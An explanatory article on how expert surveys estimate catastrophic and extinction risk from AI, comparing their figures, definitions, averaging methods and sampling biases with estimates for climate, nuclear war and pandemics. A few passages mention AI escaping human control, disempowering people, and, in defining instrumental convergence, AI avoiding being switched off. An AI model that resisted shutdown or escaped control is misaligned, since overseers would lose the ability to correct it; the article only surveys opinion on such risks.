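# How expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk compare with those for climate change, nuclear war and pandemics

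## What is being compared

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could do serious harm to people across the whole world, perhaps badly enough to threaten civilisation. Nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and asteroid impacts are familiar examples, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a more recent addition. Researchers have asked specialists and forecasters how likely each kind of disaster is. The estimates for AI tend to be among the highest and the most varied. They are hard to compare with the figures for other dangers because two percentages can refer to different outcomes or different periods, and some of the best-known figures are not probabilities.

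In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines thought the risk negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Later work compared AI with other dangers. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six. Most of that total came from AI whose goals conflict with human ones, to which he gave a one in ten chance. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, compares Ord's figures with a 2008 survey of risk specialists that arrived at a similar total. The comparison reached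 a much wider audience in 2023, when many leading technologists signed an open letter that gave no probability but called for AI extinction risk to be made a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

### Credence

Nearly every estimate of AI risk is a credence, meaning the probability a person gives to a claim. Insurers can base their estimates for house fires on counts of past fires, but there are no past human extinctions to count. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that firm estimates are difficult because some of the events are extremely rare, some have no precedent, and some would arise from several dangers acting on one another. Ord claims only that his estimates are of the right order of magnitude.

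*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) includes the same warning about its Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. The percentages describe what 272 experts believe, and nobody has checked them against how often such events happen.

### Three sizes of disaster

The smallest outcome considered here is a large harm event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines this as a single AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters, how likely such an event is by 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance.

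In the same survey, the institute asked about a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A report that described the event only as "a major AI disaster by mid-century" could cite either 62% or 1% from this survey.

Ten per cent of humanity is now more than 800 million people. There may be no example in recorded history of a catastrophe killing that share of people quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog essay on a large forecasting tournament held in 2022, points out that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5%.

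Writers also use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. One older proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. Saeri and colleagues set it at more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Using that definition, their panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, assuming governments and companies add no new AI safeguards. This result is not directly comparable with forecasts of a tenth of humanity dying, because the death threshold is about 800 times lower and a financial loss with no deaths would also count. Saeri and colleagues also caution that experts may have focused on one kind of harm and imagined different routes to it.

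The 2022 tournament's working definition of extinction was a fall in the world's population below 5,000, which is very hard to bring about. Astral Codex Ten notes that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors in bunkers and on remote islands. Even the worst pandemic might miss some isolated communities.

Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse with no recovery. The philosopher Greaves (2023) surveys several competing definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and finds it not completely clear what the notion amounts to. The best-known AI survey, by the research group AI Impacts, is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In it, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A future in which everyone lives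 but people permanently lose control of their affairs would count under that wording, but not in the tournament.

### Agreement and probability

People arguing about AI and climate often cite both the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans cause global warming and the median probability of 5% that AI researchers give to extinction from AI. The 97% is the share of scientists who accept a claim, and it doesn't measure how likely a climate catastrophe is. A scientist who accepts that claim may think the collapse of civilisation is probable or nearly impossible. The 5% is the median estimate of how likely extinction is, not the share of researchers who expect it.

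Scientific consensus is near-unanimous agreement among relevant experts that a claim is true, and the claim can be that something is unlikely. For example, ten experts might each estimate the chance that some technology will cause a global catastrophe this century. If all ten answer 1%, they have a consensus that such a catastrophe is unlikely. If six answer 0% and four answer 50%, the average is 20%, but there is no consensus, and none of the experts believes the figure is 20%. The table includes a third case, in which the ten answers are scattered.

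| The ten answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten answer 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 of 10 |
| Six answer 0%, four answer 50% | 0% | 20% | 4 of 10 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80% | 5% | 16.3% | 4 of 10 |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted (with ten people, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth). The mean is the ordinary average. A journalist describing the split panel could truthfully report that the typical expert sees no danger, that experts on average put the risk at one in five, or that four in ten experts see at least a 10% chance.

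Each summary hides some of the differences between the experts' answers. The median ignores how extreme the highest answers are, so a few wild guesses barely affect it, but it is unstable when a panel is split. If two of the six doubters changed sides, the median would rise from 0% to 50%, while the mean would rise from 20% to 30%. The mean uses every answer, so a few people can have a large effect on it. In the scattered panel, the one expert who said 80% accounts for about half of the mean. The threshold share treats 10% and 80% as the same answer. It also depends on small choices of wording, because people often give round numbers. A threshold of "more than 10%", for example, would exclude the expert who said exactly 10%.

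Real answers about AI look most like the scattered panel. On the main extinction question asked by Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median is a better guide to what the typical respondent thinks, but a planner who wanted one number and trusted everyone equally would have reason to use the mean.

The choice of average matters more when probabilities are very small. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI into yearly risks. The mean was 0.12% a year and the median 0.013%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the n forecasts together and takes the nth root, was 0.0055%, about 1/22 of the ordinary mean. Grilo left out seven forecasts of exactly zero, any one of which would have made the geometric mean zero. The individual forecasts differed far more than the averages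 did, with the one at the 95th percentile about 489,000 times the one at the 5th.

Disagreement among experts is also different from one expert's uncertainty. An expert who puts the risk at 30% is unsure whether the catastrophe will happen, while panel members who split between 0% and 60% disagree about how likely it is.

Specialists, too, can confuse a share of people with a probability. LEAP's organisers asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The average expert answered 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected. The 23% is a forecast of how the panel will vote, and a panellist could give that answer whether certain of it or only guessing.

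### Time horizons and conditions

The chance of a disaster rises with the length of the period considered. If the chance is p in each year and stays constant, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This formula works well for natural hazards. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the human genus has survived, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000 per year, or less than about 1 in 8,700 per century. The formula fits AI poorly because the danger is unlikely to be the same in 2030 as in 2090, so a yearly average like Grilo's is only a way to simplify the arithmetic.

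LEAP's forecasts of an AI-caused global catastrophe show how much an estimate can depend on its time horizon. They are also conditional on the speed of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
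|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The largest entry is 125 times the smallest, with the outcome held fixed.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome on the assumption that something else happens. Some AI surveys ask for one in a way that is easy to miss. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that machines able to do most human jobs will exist at some point, then asked how good or bad the result would be. To get an unconditional probability, a forecaster has to multiply the risk by the chance that the condition comes true, then add any risk that remains if it does not. For example, if a forecaster thinks such machines have an 80% chance of arriving this century, and that catastrophe has a 5% chance if they arrive and no chance otherwise, their overall estimate is 4%.

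The 80% in that example is realistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defines AGI here as a commercially available system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But doubt about whether AGI will arrive need not explain much of a low estimate. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and at only 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Most of that forecaster's optimism is therefore about what happens after AGI arrives.

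The multiplication works for one person's probabilities, but it can mislead when the inputs are medians from separate questions, because the person with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the next. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more careful method in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI domain experts and three superforecasters to build networks of linked questions, so that an answer about a nearer event affects the probability of a later one.

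### Whose judgement counts

No profession studies machines more capable than people in the way that climate scientists study the climate, and each group that researchers have consulted about AI risk lacks some of the relevant expertise.

Machine-learning researchers know the technology and how quickly it has advanced. Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 of them, say their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that shape outcomes. Policy scholars and economists understand those forces better, including how governments and markets might respond, but must often rely on others for technical knowledge.

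Safety specialists, who study how advanced AI could cause harm or escape human control, have usually spent the most time on the arguments, but they also probably entered the field because they were already worried about the danger. Grace and colleagues noticed that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities. This could be because thinking about the risk makes people more worried, or because worried people think about it more.

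Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, but that record covers questions that resolve within about two years. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and that both had underestimated AI progress.

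The label "expert" also needs checking. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament and worries more than most about AI, later reported noticing no one there with substantial expertise in machine learning, but McCluskey saw only a fraction of the 169 participants. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These figures come from a passage of the tournament's report that a reader quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

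Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 already showed how much the choice of group can matter. Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence gave an average of 24% to an "extremely bad" outcome, which the questionnaire described as existential catastrophe. Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI gave 18%, the 100 most-cited living authors in AI 8%, and members of the Greek AI association 6%. The pooled average was 18%, but 115 of the 170 replies came from the two conference groups, whose members had attended events that Müller, Bostrom or both organised or hosted.

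## Surveys by AI Impacts of published AI researchers

AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, whereas Müller and Bostrom got most of their replies from people who had attended particular conferences. The AI Impacts survey, called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, is the source of the widely quoted 5% estimate for extinction from AI. Katja Grace leads the survey and has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions.

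### Who took part

The 2016 and 2022 surveys each covered two publication venues, which in 2022 were the leading machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. That year the organisers invited a random half of the researchers who had published there the year before, because they were sharing their list of email addresses with another survey. They received responses from 738 people, 17% of those they contacted. The 2016 response rate was somewhat higher than in later years, according to Grace's answers to criticisms of the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

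For the 2023 survey, the team added three conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues report in the journal version of their paper, published in October 2025, that they collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) responded. The team first tested payment on two small random groups. People offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than people offered nothing, so the team then offered $50 to everyone. Researchers who had published at the two original conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample, so the longer list of venues probably explains little of the change in answers since 2022.

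The organisers kept the survey to about 16 minutes for a typical respondent by giving most questions to random subsets of people. Everyone received a question about how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity. Each person then received one of three questions about extinction. About half got a general version, and about a quarter got each of the other two. Random allocation makes each group a fair sample of all respondents, so any difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording or from chance.

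### The wording

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked all respondents about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told them to "assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist", then asked, "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be ..." Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

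The general extinction question was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." The loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general question. None of the three included an instruction to assume that HLMI will exist.

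### The 2023 answers

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

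The means on the extinction questions are two to three times the medians because an answer can be at most five points below a median of 5% but up to 95 points above it. On the general version of the question, half the respondents answered 5% or less and 47% answered 10% or more. For the overall mean to reach 16.2%, the answers of 10% or more must average between 28% and 34%, far above the median.

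People favour round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts, then jump to 10%. The median for the loss-of-control version is double that for the general version, but the share of people answering at least 10% is only four percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile. Loss of control is only one way AI might cause extinction, so the narrower question should not get higher answers than the general one. The mean answer to the "extremely bad" question was 9%, against 16.2% on the general extinction question. This is even odder, because extinction would presumably count as extremely bad, and assuming that HLMI will exist should raise the probability. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, suggested that the answers would be consistent if some people think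 severe disempowerment would be good. The format may be a simpler explanation, since respondents who must divide 100% among five outcomes have less to give to any one of them.

Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. In a question put to 671 respondents, 55% attributed concern about future AI risks to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Even so, 70% of those who answered a question on AI safety research wanted society to give it a higher priority.

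The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but other measures changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10% between 2016 and 2022.

### Common misreadings

The 5% median is an estimate of probability, and the most basic mistake is to report it as the share of AI researchers who expect human extinction. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but presumably most of them do not expect one.

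A subtler misreading appeared in January 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts headlines announcing that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines made a median sound like a conclusion the researchers had reached together, but nearly half of those who answered the general question put the chance at 10% or more.

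The headlines also left out disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) does the same when it reports that AI researchers estimate "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The 100-year version of the question, which produced that figure, also covers disempowerment. Nobody can tell from the survey how much of the 14.4% is for extinction alone. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace thinks extinction's share may be low, because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster and AI researchers often seem more worried about things other than extinction.

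Of the people who took part in the survey, 95% answered at least one of the three versions of the extinction question, so critics are mistaken to suppose that few were willing to. Only 655 people answered the 100-year version, but only about a quarter of respondents received it.

### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If they worry less about AI than those who did, the results overstate the concern in the field. This non-response bias can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a close variant of the general extinction question among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject and were surveyed before it began. The wording and the date differed a little from the AI Impacts survey, but much of the gap between the two results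 probably reflects who chose to attend.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this self-selection. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Besides offering the $50, the organisers sent an advance notice and at least four reminders. The response rate of 15% is respectable for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median rate of 26%, which implied a rate of around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a later survey of over 4,000 researchers, which had a response rate of 4%.

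Few people started the survey and then left on seeing what it was about. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. They could view three pages before having to respond, and only the third mentioned extinction.

The organisers then looked up public information on samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were about two-thirds as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people working in industry were 61% as common. Researchers in Asia were also less likely than average to reply. These differences don't seem to have raised the risk figures. Industry and academic respondents both had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, and respondents who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, so more replies from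 Asia would probably have raised the estimates.

This kind of comparison can't show whether people with similar careers hold different opinions. Grace offers a better check in the AI Impacts FAQ. She looked at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, some of whom could not remember thinking about the subject at all. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of all respondents said the subject particularly interested them. AI safety researchers may well be more eager than others to take the survey, but the median does not depend on them.

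This check does not account for sceptics who decline to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because so many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a quick way to explain why they were declining. Only 12 did, and two of them cited the harm they expected such research to do. Grace takes this as a hint that roughly 10% of non-respondents could have declined because of their opinions, though she thinks the share is probably lower.

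In the survey, 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. If a tenth of the non-respondents were sceptics who would all have done the same, and the rest thought like the respondents, that share would rise to about 47% and the median would stay at 5%. If sceptics made up more than about one in six of the non-respondents, the median would drop below 5%. That margin is not wide, and nobody has measured the real proportion of sceptics.

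The exact median therefore remains uncertain, but about 1,560 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone else dismissed the danger, these respondents would make up more than 8% of all the researchers contacted.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do work, and she suspects that busy senior people are under-represented in the sample. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely as average to respond. However, their views were close to everyone else's, with 59% giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Length of career made more difference, as only 48% of people with 20 or more years in their field gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance, so their median was below 5%.

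Mitchell also pointed out that the list of venues omits the main conferences on AI ethics. The four venues added in 2023 don't fill this gap, since they cover AI research in general. The survey represents authors at six mainstream technical venues, and specialists in the social effects of AI might have answered differently.

### Funders and organisers

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the research. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk and its influence over the industry and AI regulation.

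Grace's reply in the AI Impacts FAQ is partly about incentives. She writes that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone in particular. Much of the money it raised went to respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to funders to create it. She also told Scientific American that she has written at length about arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues hold a wider range of views than outsiders assume.

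The AI Impacts team registered its analysis plan for the 2023 survey in advance and published the anonymised answers, so anyone can recompute the results. Some evidence also suggests that the organisers' names did not affect which researchers responded. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations without logos and others with different ones, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its alarm about AI. The early response rates were all 8% or 9%. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation as she went.

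The funders' interests could still have shaped the choice of questions. An organisation with other priorities might have asked four questions about discrimination or surveillance and one about extinction. There is little sign that those interests distorted the answers.

### Vague questions

The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that the questions encourage speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, and leave unclear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. He thinks such speculation distracts from harms that are already happening.

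The survey also covered more ordinary harms. Half of the respondents rated a list of 11 worries before the survey mentioned extinction. The highest-rated worry was AI making false information easy to spread, which 86% thought deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The team asked about extinction in several ways to show whether the phrasing mattered, and the medians were always 5% or 10%.

Dietterich complained more specifically that some questions make respondents assume HLMI will be built. The "extremely bad" question does this, so its result is a conditional forecast. But the answers were higher on the extinction questions, which don't require that assumption, so the assumption cannot have produced the alarming numbers.

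Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because asking a question in several ways can show that answers are stable but not what respondents had in mind. One might have pictured rogue machines killing everyone, and another a comfortable future in which people no longer make any important decisions. Grace herself lists this among the survey's main weaknesses.

### Quick answers

Answering dozens of questions in 15 minutes is not a risk assessment. Dietterich makes the same point and adds that respondents did not have to give reasons for their answers.

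Other parts of the survey raise the same worry. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Those asked instead when machines could do every occupation gave a date of 2116, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, and they accept that such inconsistencies are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

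People may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In a study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave much lower figures for extinction after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies that a person who believes the chance is one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%. It is hard to see why such a person would enter 5%, and harder to see how the many people who entered 10% or 50% could have meant a tiny number. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave a higher median estimate for extinction or disempowerment (9%) than those who had thought little about it.

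She defends the survey on the grounds that it disproves what people used to say, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She doesn't claim that its figures are reliable forecasts. Hurried answers are enough to show that some researchers worry, but they are a weak basis for treating 5% as an estimate of the danger.

### The missing 2024 results and the age of the figures

The 2023 answers are now more than three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the FAQ describes the results as "coming soon". They were still unpublished in late March 2026, when the creator of a Manifold betting question about the next survey's median, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), extended its deadline to wait for them.

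AI has progressed much faster than the respondents expected. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years, and to solve a famous unsolved problem within 27. AI systems had done both by 2026, about two decades early. Forecasters on the site Metaculus also moved their median date for the first general AI system from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025.

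Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell. The same researchers might now give higher probabilities of disaster, but the earlier results are a reason to be cautious about assuming so.

Opinion in the field appears to have shifted. In 2023, 35% of the respondents who were asked said that slower AI progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their results does not measure how many people changed their minds.

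According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a resignation post by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic drew more than 110 million views in September 2026, and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put numbers on the risk of extinction. This publicity will make the next survey harder to run. In 2023, researchers could infer little from an invitation to discuss "the future of AI progress", but many would now guess that it would lead to questions about extinction risk.

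## Other surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

In AI Impacts' surveys of published researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment is 5%. In another survey, only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. In a third, people who lead work on AI safety gave a median chance of 25% to extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 3% and 25% figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability, and the two surveys questioned very different groups.

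### The main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey run from University College London (UCL) in June and July 2024. The researchers emailed a random sample of 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers on the preprint server arXiv since 2020, sent two reminders and offered no payment. Their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people invited.

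This group is broader than the authors at six technical venues whom AI Impacts contacted, and includes scientists in other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. About three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" People answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

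The 3.4% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Worries about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want, made up another 4.0%. Advanced AI accounted for 2.0%, unspecified fears about safety for 1.6%, and disempowerment for 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. Some of those answers had nothing to do with extinction, but AI Impacts also asked about disempowerment and loss of control, so the fairest comparison is probably with a figure between 3% and 12%.

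The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published an account of the results under a title asking whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, with the reply "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion is too strong, because the survey question shows what people worry about most, and a person can be concerned about several things. The centre acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

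A researcher might think AI is 90% likely to make political misinformation much worse within a few years and 5% likely to cause human extinction this century. If asked to name one worry, this researcher might well choose misinformation, which is nearly certain and already visible, and still honestly put the probability of extinction at 5%.

The UCL result is therefore compatible with almost any set of probabilities, because everyone who named another worry could put the chance of extinction at 5% or at zero.

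When Saeri and colleagues asked each expert on their Delphi panel to choose their three greatest concerns, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, but it ranked 20th when the experts rated how severe the harm would be. The comparison is imperfect because experts could choose any of the 24 risks as a concern but rated severity only in areas they knew.

### The case against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question because they think AI Impacts is wrong to ask researchers for a probability. In their view, this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science, and keeps respondents from describing the risk in their own way. They cite research in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step removed.

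The objection about special access is strong, and the AI Impacts team accepts that its respondents are not expert forecasters. The complaint about hidden variety applies more to headlines than to the survey question, because anyone who looks beyond the AI Impacts median can see the disagreement. An open question about the greatest worry also hides differences of opinion, because it cannot distinguish a researcher who thinks extinction is impossible from one who gives it a 20% chance but worries more about terrorists using AI. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a rare disaster needs at least a rough estimate of its probability, which a list of worries does not provide.

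O'Donovan and colleagues found that whether respondents think AGI is inevitable helps to explain their disagreement about risk. About half (51%) agreed that it is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The sceptics were five times as likely to name hype as their main worry.

### Optimism about AI in general

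Most AI researchers expect AI to do more good than harm. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, that supports the same conclusion. Pew listed authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences and emailed 7,933 people who appeared to live in the United States. When responses came in slowly, Pew tested a $25 gift card as an incentive, then offered it to everyone. It collected 1,013 responses between August and October 2024, a response rate of 12%. The list covered business and government events as well as research meetings, and included conferences on AI ethics, which AI Impacts left out.

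| Pew's question about the next 20 years | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the United States | 15% | 35% |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
| AI is unlikely to cause major harm to humans | 46% | 18% |

The last two rows leave out respondents who answered "somewhat likely" or gave no answer, about a third of the experts. "Major harm" could mean mass unemployment to one respondent and extinction to another. Nobody can turn these answers into a probability of catastrophe, but they show that the experts who responded were much less worried than the public.

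Many AI researchers are both optimistic and seriously concerned about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, while only 21% held a mainly positive view. Someone in the larger group could tell Pew that AI will be good for the country and also tell AI Impacts that it has a 10% chance of ending humanity.

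Doubts about AGI may also keep some estimates low. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the same survey, 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. The members did not estimate the chance of catastrophe, but someone who thinks that current methods will not lead to AGI has less reason to fear it soon. They gave their answers before the rapid advances of 2026.

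### Familiarity and concern

Some estimates may also be low because many researchers have never studied the arguments for high ones. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of this. P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of those invited had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Field also contacted about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents said how well they knew certain technical terms, then rated their agreement with nine statements.

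About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think the danger is real but public discussion exaggerates it.

Many respondents knew little of the vocabulary of AI safety. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard the term or had heard it and knew nothing more. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but the results show that this is the share who knew it fairly well or better.)

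People who were more familiar with the term were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 people knew the term, so the 15% represents about four of them.

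Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But people may have studied the research because they were already concerned, as may also be true of the AI Impacts respondents who had thought most about the risk. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know the terms from their jobs. The correlation between familiarity and concern is so weak that this group could account for much of it.

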